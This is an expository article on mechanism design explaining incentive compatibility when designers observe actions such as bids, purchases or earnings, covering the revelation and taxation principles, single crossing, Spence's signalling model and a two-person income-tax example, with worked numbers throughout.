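# Incentive compatibility when a mechanism uses observed actions instead of reported types

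## What does it mean for a mechanism to be truthful?

Mechanism design is the branch of economics and game theory that studies how to choose rules for a group decision when the participants know things that the rule-maker does not. A government planning a bridge does not know what the bridge is worth to each resident, and a seller does not know what each buyer would pay. The designer can ask, but people who can see how the designer will use their answers may gain by misreporting. Economists call a rule *incentive compatible*, or loosely "truthful", when nobody can gain this way. Under many rules, however, the designer does not ask for this information and instead observes actions, such as bids in an auction or earnings in a tax system.

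### Types, actions and outcomes

A participant's *type*, written t, is their private information. In an auction, this is usually what the item is worth to the bidder; in other settings, it might be a worker's ability or a firm's costs. A *mechanism* consists of a set of permitted actions for each participant and an outcome rule g. The rule turns the list of chosen actions, written a, into an outcome g(a), such as who gets the item and who pays what.

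Preferences are not part of the mechanism. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), illustrates this with an election. The outcome is who won, and the payoff is how each player feels about it. Legislators can change g directly, but they must take people's preferences as given. Let u(x, t) be the utility that a participant of type t gets from outcome x.

The running example has a seller with one item and two bidders. The bidders' values for the item are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. A bidder with value t who wins and pays p gains t − p, while a loser pays nothing and gains nothing. Each bidder knows their own value but only the distribution of the other's.

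The example goes back to the economist Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which compares such an auction to a parlour game. Each player draws a card from a deck whose make-up everyone knows, looks at it privately, and bids. The deck represents what economists now call a *common prior*, a single probability distribution over everyone's types from which all participants (and usually the designer) derive their beliefs.

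Under the *first-price* rule, the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. A bidder who bids their full value gains nothing by winning, so a sensible bidder bids less, even though this lowers the chance of winning. How much less depends on the rival. Suppose the rival's value is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the rival always bids half of it. A bidder with value t who bids a (up to one half) then wins whenever the rival's value is below 2a, which has probability 2a. The expected gain is 2a(t − a), which is largest at a = t/2, so the best reply is also to bid half one's value.

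A *strategy* s is a plan of this sort, with an action s(t) for every type the person might have. The bidder has only one type, but the rival does not know which, and so has to reckon with the whole plan. An *equilibrium* (in full, a Bayes–Nash equilibrium) is a plan for every type of every participant from which no type gains by departing alone. With t′ for the other person's type and E for the average over t′ under the common prior, the requirement in a symmetric case like this one is

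E[u(g(s(t), s(t′)), t)] ≥ E[u(g(a, s(t′)), t)] for every type t and every permitted action a.

In the example, s(t) = t/2 satisfies the inequality. The inequality requires only that each type prefer its own action to every alternative, and it doesn't refer to honesty. Vickrey showed that with N bidders, the only equilibrium is for each to bid (N − 1)/N of their value.

### Truth as an equilibrium

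The question of honesty arises in *direct mechanisms*, where participants can only report a type. In an *indirect mechanism*, outcomes depend on something else, such as bids, purchases or earnings. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979) drew this distinction in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules* and cautioned that people in a direct mechanism need not report their true types, even in equilibrium. A questionnaire about types is therefore a direct mechanism even if people answer it dishonestly.

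*Incentive compatibility* is the further property that honest answers are an equilibrium. Let r be any report that a person of type t might make. The Bayesian form of the constraint is

E[u(g(t, t′), t)] ≥ E[u(g(r, t′), t)] for every t and r.

Truth has to be the best report on average, given that the other person is truthful too. The stronger, dominant-strategy form drops the averaging and the assumption about the other person:

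u(g(t, r′), t) ≥ u(g(r, r′), t) for every t, every r, and every report r′ the other person might make.

The second-price auction meets the stronger standard. Bidders report their values, the higher report wins, and the winner pays the loser's report. Vickrey recommended this pricing rule for sealed tenders. If a bidder's value is 0.6, reporting 0.8 instead changes the result only when the rival's report is between 0.6 and 0.8. The bidder then wins at a loss, paying 0.7, say, for something worth 0.6. Reporting 0.4 changes the result only when the rival's report is between 0.4 and 0.6, and the bidder then misses an item that might have cost 0.5. A bidder's report affects whether they win but not the price they pay if they do, so a false report can only add bad purchases or lose good ones. The bidder therefore needs no beliefs about the rival to know that reporting truthfully is best.

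The truthful rule and the first-price rule give the bidder the same expected gain here, and the seller the same expected revenue. The bidder with value 0.6 reports 0.6 under the truthful rule and shades the bid to 0.3 under the first-price rule. Under either rule, this bidder wins with probability 0.6 and pays 0.3 on average when winning, for an expected gain of 0.18.

A truthful mechanism may also fail to collect enough money to cover its costs. In an example from badger's (2014) LessWrong post, *Incentive compatibility and the Revelation Principle*, two housemates are deciding whether to spend $300 on painting a room. They paint if their reported values total at least $300, and each then pays $300 minus the other's reported value. Honesty is a dominant strategy for the same reason as in the second-price auction. But if both value the painted room at $200, each pays only $100, leaving them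 $100 short of the cost.

The Bayesian constraint rules out mechanisms in which someone expects to gain by lying, as in an example from *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory* (Myerson 2007). A seller values an object at either $0 or $80, and a buyer values it at either $100 or $20, all equally likely and independent. A mediator collects their reports and, whenever the buyer's reported value is higher, recommends trade at the price halfway between the two. A seller with value $0 who reports it honestly sells at $10 or $50, depending on the buyer, for an average profit of $30. If the same seller claims $80, the sale to the $20 buyer is lost but the $100 buyer pays $90, so lying raises the average profit to $45.

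Myerson then adjusts the plan so that the lie no longer earns more than honesty. When exactly one trader is eager (a $0 seller or a $100 buyer), trade goes ahead with probability only 5/6, at a price that gives the eager side a profit of $20 instead of $10. Two eager traders still trade for certain at $50. The $0 seller now expects $33.33 whether he lies or not, so he has no reason to lie. The reluctant types break even when they trade, so the plan also meets the *participation constraint*, the requirement that each type do at least as well by taking part as by staying out. However, one time in twelve, a trade that would have benefited both sides does not happen.

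This repaired plan is incentive compatible only in the Bayesian sense, meaning that honesty is the best policy on average over the buyer's possible types. If the seller learned beforehand that the buyer had reported $100, honesty would earn the seller $50 and the lie would earn an average of $66.67, so the seller would do better to lie.

### Three kinds of observable action

A designer can base outcomes on very different kinds of action. A bid, for example, is a message inside the mechanism. Bidding 0.3 takes no more effort than bidding 0.7, whatever the bidder's value, and the bid matters only through the outcome it leads to, so the participant's payoff is still u(g(a), t).

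Earning an income or studying for a degree is a real action whose cost depends on who takes it. An able worker, for example, needs fewer hours to reach a given income than a less able one. The payoff becomes u(g(a), t) − c(a, t), where c is the cost of action a to type t, and the participant bears that cost whatever the designer does with the observation. Much of the theory of such actions rests on *single crossing*, the condition that a higher type always finds an increase in the action less costly, or more worthwhile, than a lower type does. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), its background paper for the prize Hurwicz shared, traces the property to the economists James Mirrlees and Michael Spence.

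*Evidence* is a document or fact that only some types can show, so a person's type determines which actions they can take. For example, anyone can claim on a form to have a university degree, which is only a report. Earning the degree is an action that takes years of work and is harder for some people than for others. The genuine certificate is evidence, because only a graduate can produce it.

Vickrey recognized that traders can mislead a mechanism through their actions as well as their reports. He imagined a public agency trying to find the competitive price of a commodity, and noted that it would have to rely on both. Traders could understate their demand, or they could actually buy less to move the price in their favor. Buying less means giving up some purchases they would otherwise make, but they may still benefit overall.

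### Hidden types and hidden actions

Observed actions also differ from the hidden actions studied in much of the literature on incentives. Myerson describes a mediator who collects private information and then recommends what each person should do. People may lie about what they know (*adverse selection*, the hidden-type problem), or they may ignore the recommendation where nobody can check (*moral hazard*, the hidden-action problem). His definition of incentive compatibility requires a plan to make people both honest and obedient.

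The two problems can call for opposite remedies. Myerson (2009), in *Fundamental theory of institutions*, compares two versions of a manager running a risky project with someone else's money. In the first, the manager privately knows whether the chance of success is high or low, and the project is worth funding only if it is high. A flat wage solves this, because a manager who gets the same pay either way has no reason to lie. In the second, the chance of success is p if the manager behaves and a smaller q if not, and misbehaving brings a private benefit B. A flat wage now gives the manager no reason to behave. The manager must receive at least B/(p − q) − A on success, where A is the collateral lost on failure. With p = 0.8, q = 0.4, B = 10 and A = 5, this minimum is 20, which gives the manager an expected payoff of 15 from either behaving or misbehaving.

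In an earnings tax or an auction, the designer can see the action, and only the type behind it is hidden. The question is therefore whether each type will choose the action the designer intends for it.

### Where the idea came from

In the 1950s the economist Paul Samuelson argued that people would understate their interest in public goods to pay less for them, and conjectured that no decentralised system could prevent this. In 1972 Hurwicz introduced the term "incentive compatibility" and found that the same problem arises with ordinary private goods. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that, apart from trivial cases, every voting system that doesn't involve chance is open to strategic voting. Both results concern people who have a best choice whatever others do. To study people who act on beliefs about one another, theorists needed a model of games with private information,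 which Vickrey and John Harsanyi provided (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2020). By the end of the 1970s several authors, including Myerson and the trio of Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin, had independently arrived at the revelation principle, which links equilibria of arbitrary mechanisms to truthful direct mechanisms.

That theorem did much to tie incentive compatibility to truthful reporting, but the term had been used more loosely. Dasgupta and colleagues apply it to the whole task of designing a game whose equilibrium outcomes are the ones the planner wants, whatever messages the participants send. Hurwicz was certainly interested in more than type reports. In the Hurwicz lecture he dwells on a scheme by Theodore Groves and John Ledyard for funding public goods, in which each participant simply names a number within set limits. He remarks that such a person "is not answering any question".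 He also wanted the theory to cover illegal moves, since an equilibrium among permitted actions is of little use if people do better by breaking the rules. Lancashire (2026), in *Beyond Hurwicz*, goes further and reads the 1972 definition itself as covering any action that carries out the intended rule. Lancashire's wider theory is unorthodox, but the lecture gives some support to this reading.

Gibbard had already met the difficulty that this wider view raises. His proof uses a "game form", his term for a mechanism, meaning any scheme that makes an outcome depend on individual actions. *Allan Gibbard* (Vlek, 2009), a set of lecture slides on the proof, explains that nothing in a game form marks one action as the honest one, so it makes no sense to call a game form manipulable. To speak of manipulation, one has to add a separate function that matches each set of preferences with the action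 that would honestly express it.

The first-price auction shows why that addition matters. Suppose the seller's instructions are "state what the item is worth to you; the highest statement wins and the winner pays it". This is a direct mechanism, and a bidder with value 0.6 who writes 0.3 has lied. Now suppose the instructions are "name the price you are offering". The slips of paper, the winner and the payment stay the same, but the bidder who writes 0.3 has not lied, because they made an offer and stood ready to honour it. When a mechanism uses earnings or purchases, people make no statement that could be false. What does it mean to be truthful in a mechanism that never asks for a type?

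## If nobody reports a type, does incentive compatibility disappear?

In a first-price auction, the seller never asks bidders what the item is worth to them. If a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.3 in equilibrium, she must still prefer that bid to every other, including 0.2, the equilibrium bid of someone with value 0.4. Bidding 0.2 would have the same effect as lying about her value, because she would get the chance of winning and the price meant for someone with a lower value. In equilibrium nobody gains by doing this. By the revelation principle, truthful reporting would therefore also be an equilibrium if the seller asked for values and converted them into the equilibrium bids.

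### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle* is the theorem that, under certain assumptions, any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism is also the truthful equilibrium outcome of some direct mechanism. Its short proof shows what form the truth-telling constraint takes when nobody reports a type.

Start with any mechanism that has an outcome rule g, and take an equilibrium in which a person of type t chooses the action s(t). As before, two participants in symmetric positions are enough to show the idea. Build a direct mechanism by composing the outcome rule with the strategy:

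f(t, t′) = g(s(t), s(t′)).

People now report types. The designer works out which action a person of each reported type would have taken in the original mechanism, then applies the original rule to those actions. If everyone is honest, the outcome is the same as in the original mechanism.

To see why people would be honest, go back to the equilibrium of the original mechanism. No type gains there by switching to any other permitted action, and that includes the action s(r) that some other type r takes:

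E[u(g(s(t), s(t′)), t)] ≥ E[u(g(s(r), s(t′)), t)].

By the definition of f, the left side is what a person of type t expects from reporting t, and the right side is what the same person expects from reporting r. In other words,

E[u(f(t, t′), t)] ≥ E[u(f(r, t′), t)] for every t and r,

which is the Bayesian truth-telling constraint. "Type t would rather take its own action than r's" and "type t would rather report t than r" are the same inequality. Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, remarks that a bidder who could gain by lying to the seller in the direct version could already have gained by "lying to himself" in the original auction.

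The same steps work for dominant strategies. If s(t) is the best action whatever the others do, substituting s(r) as before, but without the averages, shows that honest reporting is best whatever the others report. Each type also expects the same payoff from f as from the original mechanism, so anyone willing to take part in one is willing to take part in the other.

The argument needs an adjustment when the action itself is costly, as earning an income is. The direct version must then specify both the action and the designer's response to it. A person who reports ability r must earn the income s(r) and pay the tax on it. If their true type is t, their payoff is u(g(s(r)), t) − c(s(r), t). The cost of earning a given income depends on the person's true type, not the reported one. An able worker who claims to be less able must earn the lower income, but needs fewer hours to do so than a less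 able worker would. The proof then works as before, with the new payoff on both sides of the inequality.

A designer can enforce an instruction to earn s(r) only if it can see the income. Myerson's Nobel lecture gives a more general version of the theorem that covers actions nobody can check. In it, a mediator recommends the action each person would have chosen in the original equilibrium, even if that meant disobeying the original recommendation, so people have no reason to disobey the new one. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026), which extends the theorem to interactions over many periods, stresses that the theorem concerns private information, not whether the designer can observe the action.

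### A seller who shades the bids

In the running example the equilibrium bid is half the bidder's value, so the direct version is easy to describe. Each bidder tells the seller a value, and the seller enters a bid of half that amount on the bidder's behalf. If the rival is honest, a bidder who reports r wins with probability r and pays r/2. With a true value of t, the expected gain is

(t − r/2)r = t²/2 − (t − r)²/2.

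The gain is largest at r = t, where the last term vanishes. Any misreport costs the bidder half the square of the misstatement, whether it is too high or too low. For a bidder with value 0.6, the possibilities include these:

| Report | Bid the seller enters | Chance of winning | Gain on winning | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.135 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.160 |
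| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.160 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.10 | 0.100 |

The top row shows a bidder who keeps shading out of habit. The bidder halves the value, the seller halves it again, and the resulting bid of 0.15 wins too rarely.

The seller earns the same from the auction, where bidders bid half their values, as from its direct version, where the seller halves the values they report. In both, the winner pays half of the higher value. The higher of two values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages 2/3, so expected revenue is 1/3.

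This direct version differs from the second-price auction, although both make honesty an equilibrium and bring in 1/3 on average. Suppose the bidder with value 0.6 found out that the rival had reported 0.2. In the second-price auction, the bidder would still have no reason to lie, since any winning report would mean paying 0.2. In the direct version of the first-price auction, the bidder would now want to report just over 0.2 and pay about 0.1, instead of reporting honestly and paying 0.3. Honesty is optimal in the direct version only on average over the rival's types, because the proof derives it from the first-price equilibrium, which also holds only on average.

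The seller also has to know that one half is the right fraction. *Strategically Analogous Mechanisms* (Feffer and Tokarski, 2026) points out that the rules of a first-price auction treat a given bid the same way whatever the distribution of values, whereas the direct version generally changes with that distribution.

### Actions that no type takes

Even if f is truthful, a particular indirect mechanism may not work. The truth-telling constraint ensures only that type t does at least as well with s(t) as with any action another type takes. Equilibrium requires this for every permitted action, so the designer must also deter actions that no type is meant to take.

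In the first-price auction, no type bids more than 0.5, and no type would gain by doing so, because a bid of 0.5 already wins for certain. But suppose the seller adds a box to the bidding slip that says "I will take it now for 0.4", and the rival still bids half their value. A bidder with value t who ticks the box gains t − 0.4 for certain, compared with an expected t²/2 from the usual bid. Ticking the box is better for every value above about 0.55. Bidding half one's value is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even though truthful reporting is still optimal under the rule "report a value and the seller bids half of it".

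Tax design raises the same problem less obviously. In *When a Price is Enough*, Renes and Zoutman (2014) consider a government that wants each type of person to choose a particular package of work, consumption and saving. In a direct mechanism, a person reports a type and receives one of these packages. In a market with taxes, the same person chooses each amount separately and can assemble a package the government intended for nobody, such as the low earnings of one type with the high savings of another. Such choices are called *joint deviations*. Even if taxes give a person no reason to make small changes to the intended package, the person may still prefer a very different package that is available.

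The government could forbid every package that it does not intend for any type. The economist Peter Hammond proved in 1979 that at least one tax system of this kind exists for any incentive-compatible allocation. Renes and Zoutman object that such a system gives up the free choice and low administrative costs that make markets attractive, and they identify two broad cases in which ordinary taxes are enough. In one, the government intends every available package for some type, so there are no unused actions to deter. This is true of Mirrlees's original 1971 model of income tax, where people choose only how much to work and consume.

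The other case is an allocation that is already efficient given what the government can know, meaning that no feasible change would help one person without harming another. Renes and Zoutman show that if such an allocation left someone with an attractive joint deviation, some joint deviation would make that person better off and raise at least as much tax. This would help one person at nobody's expense, so the allocation could not have been efficient. The proof assumes that people's choices have no side effects on others and that the tax schedule meets a technical condition. A government that cares about something other than people's own welfare may still need quotas or prohibitions.

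In *The Revelation Principle without Rational Expectations*, Rubbini (2024) proves the principle in steps, the first of which deletes every action that no type takes. Where two types share an action, he then duplicates it so that each type has its own. Finally, he renames each action after the type that takes it, which gives a direct mechanism. Deleting unused actions cannot upset an equilibrium, because it only removes alternatives, but adding actions can, as the box on the bidding slip did.

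Even deleting an action that nobody takes can matter under weaker assumptions about how people play. Suppose each participant only has to choose sensibly given some defensible belief about the others, even if that belief is wrong. One participant's choice may then be sensible only because they believe another might take the unused action. Rubbini shows that under this standard some outcomes can be achieved only with an indirect mechanism.

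### The taxation principle

A designer who deals with a single participant, or with many participants separately, doesn't need reports. Suppose a phone company sells a small data plan and a large one, and both cost nothing to supply. Light users would pay up to $10 for the small plan and $12 for the large one, while heavy users would pay up to $14 for the small plan and $30 for the large one. The two groups are equally common, and the company cannot tell them apart.

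The company could ask customers which kind of user they are, then sell the small plan for $10 to those who say "light" and the large plan for $26 to those who say "heavy". Both kinds of user would do at least as well by answering honestly as by lying. A heavy user gains $4 by telling the truth (30 − 26) and $4 by lying (14 − 10), while a light user who claimed to be heavy would lose $14. But the company doesn't need to ask, because it can post the two prices and let people choose which plan to buy.

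The *taxation principle* generalises the example. With one participant, every truthful direct mechanism amounts to a price list for observable choices. A person who reports t receives x(t) and pays p(t). If two reports led to the same x at different prices, anyone facing the higher price would switch to the other report, so a truthful mechanism has only one price for each x. The designer can instead list these prices, leave off anything that no type receives, and let people choose. Because the mechanism was truthful, a person of type t likes x(t) at its price at least as well as anything else on the list.

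Conversely, given any price list, the designer can ask people for their types and give each person what their type would have chosen, and nobody gains by misreporting. In *Sampling and Representation Complexity of Revenue Maximization* (2014), the principle is that a mechanism for one buyer is truthful if and only if such a price list exists.

When someone is indifferent between options, as the heavy user is, the menu alone doesn't determine their choice. *Mechanism Design for Public Health Referrals* (2026), which credits the principle to the economist Jean-Charles Rochet, pairs each menu with a rule for selecting among equally good options. The phone company could break the tie by charging a cent less for the large plan.

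An income tax is a price list of this kind. The government publishes the tax due at each income, people decide how much to earn, and nobody reports their ability. Soviet theorists studied similar arrangements at about the same time as Western economists, largely in isolation from them. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, describes a 1971 theorem by Yu. B. Germeier about games in which one player first announces a response to every choice the other might make. Novikov also matches the revelation principle with the "fair play principle", which V. N. Burkov formulated in Moscow in 1969 for planning within organisations.

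When there are several participants, each person's price list depends on the others. *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation* (2016) describes this for auctions of several items. In equilibria where nobody would regret their choice after learning everyone's values, each bidder faces a price list that depends only on the other bidders' values. In the second-price auction, the list is "nothing for 0, or the item for whatever the rival reports". A seller cannot print this list in advance, because the price comes from another person's action.

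In the first-price auction, a bidder can only work out an average price list. Against a rival who bids half their value, a bid of b (up to one half) wins with probability q = 2b and costs b when it wins, so a chance q of winning costs q²/2 on average. A bidder with value t maximizes tq − q²/2 by choosing q = t. In the second-price auction, a report of r wins with probability r and costs r²/2 on average, so each chance of winning has the same average price in both auctions.

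This explains why every bidder expects the same gain from both auctions and why the seller expects the same revenue. In *Optimal Auction Design*, Myerson proved a general version, the revenue equivalence theorem. If bidders have independent types and care only about average gains and losses, the seller's expected revenue depends only on who gets the item in each situation and how much each bidder's lowest type expects to gain. Myerson derived this from the truth-telling constraints, but the revelation principle extends it to auctions in which nobody reports a value.

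### What "moot" can mean

In the simplest sense, truthful reporting is no longer an issue once a designer observes actions, because there is no report to be true. But the designer still has to check that each type prefers the action meant for it. For example, a tax that leads able people to earn less than the government planned has an incentive problem, even though nobody has made a false report.

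Under the revelation principle's assumptions, a designer can attain the same outcomes through truthful reports as through costless messages or purchases. The revelation principle shows that truthful reports can achieve whatever other actions achieve in equilibrium. Conversely, the taxation principle lets a designer with one participant replace the reports with a price list. With several participants, the designer can replace each report with a bid or another costless message that serves the same purpose. A particular questionnaire and a particular auction can still produce different outcomes.

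"Moot" can also mean that reports would add nothing to what the actions show. In the first-price equilibrium, only a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.3, so a seller who has seen the bid learns nothing more by asking for the value. The bid reveals the value only because bidders expect to pay what they bid. If they expected the seller to infer the value from a bid of 0.3 and charge 0.6, they would bid differently.

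In other mechanisms, the action reveals less than the type. Rubbini gives the example of an item that might be worth $0, $50 or $100 to a bidder, and an auctioneer who does not want to sell for less than $51. In a direct mechanism, the bidder reports which of the three values is correct. But the auctioneer only needs to know whether the item is worth more than $50, and can learn this from whether the bidder offers to buy at $51. A full report would also separate bidders at $0 from those at $50, a distinction the auctioneer does not need.

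Private information can still cost the designer money when nobody reports a type. If the phone company could tell light users from heavy users, it would sell everyone the large plan, at $12 to light users and $30 to heavy users, for an average of $21 per customer. With posted prices of $10 for the small plan and $26 for the large one, it averages $18, and no other mechanism can do better. The company loses an average of $1 per customer by selling light users the small plan, and another $2 by discounting the large plan to keep heavy users from choosing the small one.

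The auction shows the same thing. Suppose the item is worth nothing to the seller. A seller who knew both values could charge the bidder with the higher value that full amount and earn 2/3 on average. The ordinary first-price and second-price auctions earn 1/3 on average. Adding a minimum price of 0.5 to the second-price auction raises this to 5/12. Half the time, exactly one bidder has a value above 0.5 and pays 0.5. A quarter of the time, both do, and the winner pays 2/3 on average. In the remaining quarter of cases, the item goes unsold even though both bidders value it more than the seller does.

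Myerson's analysis of optimal auctions implies that no auction can earn more than 5/12 here. The seller therefore loses at least a quarter of a unit to the bidders' private information, and switching from reports to bids recovers none of it.

### Why economists use direct mechanisms

Economists value the revelation principle mainly because it lets them make claims about what any auction can earn. Myerson observes that the seller's problem looks unmanageable at first, because a seller could invent games of any size or complexity. The principle lets economists search only the truthful direct mechanisms, which can be described by a list of inequalities.

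In Myerson's trading example (a seller with value $0 or $80, a buyer with value $100 or $20), this method shows why the probability of trade when only one side is eager could not exceed 5/6. Suppose a plan treats the two sides alike and always lets two eager traders trade at $50. When exactly one trader is eager, let q be the probability of trade and y the eager side's profit from it. An eager trader's expected profit is qy/2 + 25 from being honest and q(100 − y)/2 from pretending to be reluctant. Honesty is at least as profitable only if q is at most 25/(50 − y). The reluctant side accepts the trade only if y is at most 20, so q is at most 5/6.

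Every plan of this kind therefore loses some worthwhile trades. By the revelation principle, the same limit applies to haggling, sealed offers or any other procedure whose equilibrium treats the two sides alike, even if nobody states a value.

Once researchers have found the best direct mechanism, they can look for a more realistic one with the same outcome. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this step "translating back", and notes that economists do not intend direct mechanisms to describe real institutions. *Stable Mechanisms* (2026) calls direct mechanisms a "technical device" for analysts.

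The revelation principle gives only a necessary condition for putting a rule into practice. Hammond (1993), in *A Revelation Principle for (Boundedly) Bayesian Rationalizable Strategies*, complains that people often misread it as a sufficient condition. If no truthful direct mechanism produces an outcome, no other mechanism does either. But even if a truthful direct mechanism exists, its participants may settle on another equilibrium in which they misreport, so the theorem doesn't imply that a designer should ask people for their types.

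Asking for types can also expose more information than the outcome requires. Haupt and Hitzig (2021), in *Contextually Private Mechanisms*, point out that the loser of a truthful auction reveals exactly what they would have paid, even though the seller only needed to know that it was below some threshold. They cite a lawsuit in which Texas and other states accuse Google of using advertisers' honest bids to set personalised minimum prices in later auctions.

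A descending auction avoids this exposure. The price falls until someone stops it and buys, which gives the same outcome as a sealed first-price auction. The losers reveal only that they were not yet willing to buy. So an observed action can have a practical advantage over a report, even when both lead to the same allocation and payment.

The equivalence between actions and truthful reports rests on several assumptions. A single designer must commit to the rule and keep to it after seeing what people do. Participants must share a prior that the designer also knows. *Stable Mechanisms* shows that the simple version of the principle can fail when the designer has to learn the prior from the messages themselves. Participants must also know their own types, act simultaneously and reach the equilibrium the designer intends. Whitmeyer (2026), in *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle*,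 proves that the principle holds in every environment only if the designer assumes that people will play the equilibrium it likes best. Every type must also be able to imitate every other. When some people can show evidence that others lack, *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* requires the reports in the direct version to respect the same limits. Finally, the designer must care only about the outcome, not about how much information it collects or how hard participants have to think.

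## How can an observed action stand in for a report?

An employer who pays able workers more cannot identify them by asking, because everyone would claim to be able. The employer can instead pay more to people who have done something that able workers find easier, such as finishing a difficult course. If the extra pay makes the course worthwhile for able workers but not for anyone else, only able workers will take it. Economists call it *sorting* when different types of people choose different actions because an action is harder for some types than for others.

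### Single crossing

Take a low type L and a high type H, and two levels of some action, a smaller one a and a larger one a′. Let R be the extra reward for choosing a′ over a. The high type chooses a′ if R covers the extra cost to them, and the low type stays at a if R does not exceed the extra cost to them. Both happen when

c(a′, H) − c(a, H) ≤ R ≤ c(a′, L) − c(a, L).

Under single crossing, increasing the action always costs the high type less than the low type, so for every pair of actions some reward R lies between the two extra costs. If the extra costs were equal, only one value of R would satisfy both inequalities, and both types would be indifferent. If the high type had the larger extra cost, no reward would work, because any reward that attracted the high type would also attract the low type.

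The name comes from a graph with the action on one axis and pay on the other. For each type, a curve joins the combinations that leave that type equally well off. The low type needs more extra pay than the high type for each extra unit of the action, so its curve is steeper everywhere and the two curves can cross only once.

When there are many types, the condition also lets the designer check each type only against its neighbours instead of checking every pair. If a type does not want to move up to the next type's action, no lower type does either, because the same move costs lower types more.

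In an auction, single crossing comes from the benefit of the action rather than its cost. A higher bid raises the chance of winning, and that increase is worth more to a bidder who values the item more. An extra ten percentage points of winning is worth 0.06 to a bidder with value 0.6 and 0.04 to a bidder with value 0.4.

### Education as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives the classic example. Suppose that low-ability workers produce 1 and high-ability workers produce 2. Effort e spent on education costs a low-ability worker e and a high-ability worker e/2. Education makes nobody more productive. Employers see education but not ability, and competition forces them to pay each worker what they expect that worker to produce.

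Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone whose education reaches some standard e, and 1 to everyone else. Nobody then has a reason to choose anything except zero or exactly e. A low-ability worker gets 1 without the education and 2 − e with it, so they stay out if e is at least 1. A high-ability worker gets 2 − e/2 with it and 1 without, so they take it if e is at most 2. Any standard between 1 and 2 therefore separates the types. The cheapest, e = 1, costs each high-ability worker 1/2 and leaves them with 1.5. (Low-ability workers are then indifferent, and a standard slightly above 1 would settle the matter.)

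These inequalities do not select the least costly standard. If employers believe that only people with an education of 1.8 are able, able workers will get that much education, keep just 1.1 after costs, and confirm the belief.

If nobody got an education, employers would pay everyone the average wage, which is 1 + h when a share h of workers has high ability. Low-ability workers would always prefer this to the 1 they get under the separating standard, and high-ability workers would prefer it to their 1.5 whenever h is more than one half. If 60% of workers have high ability, for example, everyone could get 1.6. But a high-ability worker who skipped education on their own would get only 1, because employers would take them for a low-ability worker.

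Autor's (2016) lecture notes on Spence's paper use the model to show that a free market can produce too much information. Total output in the example is the same with or without education, but the signal moves pay from one group to the other and uses up 1/2 per able worker.

Information is more valuable when it changes what people do. *Signaling, Screening, and Information* sets out a version in which workers' productivity depends on which of two jobs they do. Suppose everyone produces 1 in an ordinary job, while in a skilled job able workers produce 2 and others produce nothing. If fewer than half of workers are able, an employer who cannot tell them apart will put everybody in the ordinary job. An education standard of e = 1 lets the employer move able workers to the skilled job, which raises each one's output by 1 at a cost of 1/2. The education is therefore worth its cost even though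 it teaches nothing.

Asking workers for their type would not by itself let the employer avoid the waste, because everyone would report "high" if that report required no effort. Suppose a direct mechanism requires anyone who reports "high" to put in e = 1 and pays them 2, while anyone who reports "low" does nothing and receives 1. A low-ability worker gets 1 from honesty and 2 − 1 = 1 from lying. A high-ability worker gets 1.5 from honesty and 1 from lying. These are the same inequalities as in the education market, and each high-ability worker still loses 1/2.

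The waste depends on how much other workers could gain by imitating the able ones. An employer without competitors could offer able workers a bonus of only 0.2. An effort of 0.2 would then be enough to deter the others, at a cost of 0.1 per able worker. Spence's employers cannot do this, because a rival would offer the able workers more.

It also depends on the ratio between the two types' costs. If a unit of effort costs the low type k and the high type m, the lowest standard that deters the low type is 1/k, and meeting it costs the high type m/k. Halving both costs doubles the standard but leaves the high type's total cost unchanged. But if help goes mainly to the low type, m/k rises towards 1, and signalling costs the high type nearly all of the pay gap.

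AI writing tools seem to have had this effect on job applications. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies the online labour platform Freelancer.com, where a tailored application used to signal quality because it took effort to write. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) found that an AI cover-letter tool on the same platform improved the letters of weaker writers most. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found the largest improvements among lower-quality applicants, and concluded that cover letters had become less informative. However, *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (Qian and Yu, 2026) cites evidence that simpler writing assistance raised hiring by making résumés clearer.

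### Taxing earnings instead of ability

In Mirrlees's income-tax problem, a government wants to help people who have a low capacity to earn, but it observes only their earnings. *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1982) reduces the problem to two people. Each has utility ln(C) + ln(10 − E), where C is consumption and E is effort. Person A earns 2 per unit of effort and person B earns 1, so any increase in earnings takes A half the effort it takes B. The government wants to maximise the sum of their utilities.

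If the government could observe wages, it would take 5 from A and give it to B, however much either of them earned. Since it sees only earnings, it has to set an earnings limit. Anyone who earns no more than the limit receives a transfer T, and anyone who earns more pays T. But A might work less to stay within the limit and collect the transfer meant for B.

| Scheme | Transfer | A earns | B earns | A's utility | B's utility | Sum |
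|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | none | 10.0 | 5.0 | 3.912 | 3.219 | 7.131 |
| Limit at what B would choose to earn | 1.250 | 10.625 | 4.375 | 3.783 | 3.454 | 7.237 |
| Limit below what B would choose | 1.575 | 10.788 | 3.600 | 3.748 | 3.500 | 7.248 |
| Wages observable | 5.000 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 3.337 | 4.030 | 7.366 |

Nichols and Zeckhauser calculated the figures for the three schemes that the government can run; the figures for observable wages follow from the same utility function. In the second scheme, B chooses how much to earn, and the transfer can be at most 1.25, because A would reduce their earnings to get a larger one. In the third, the government holds B's earnings down to 3.6, although with that transfer B would rather earn about 4.21. B is still better off than in the second scheme, because A no longer wants to imitate B and the transfer can be larger.

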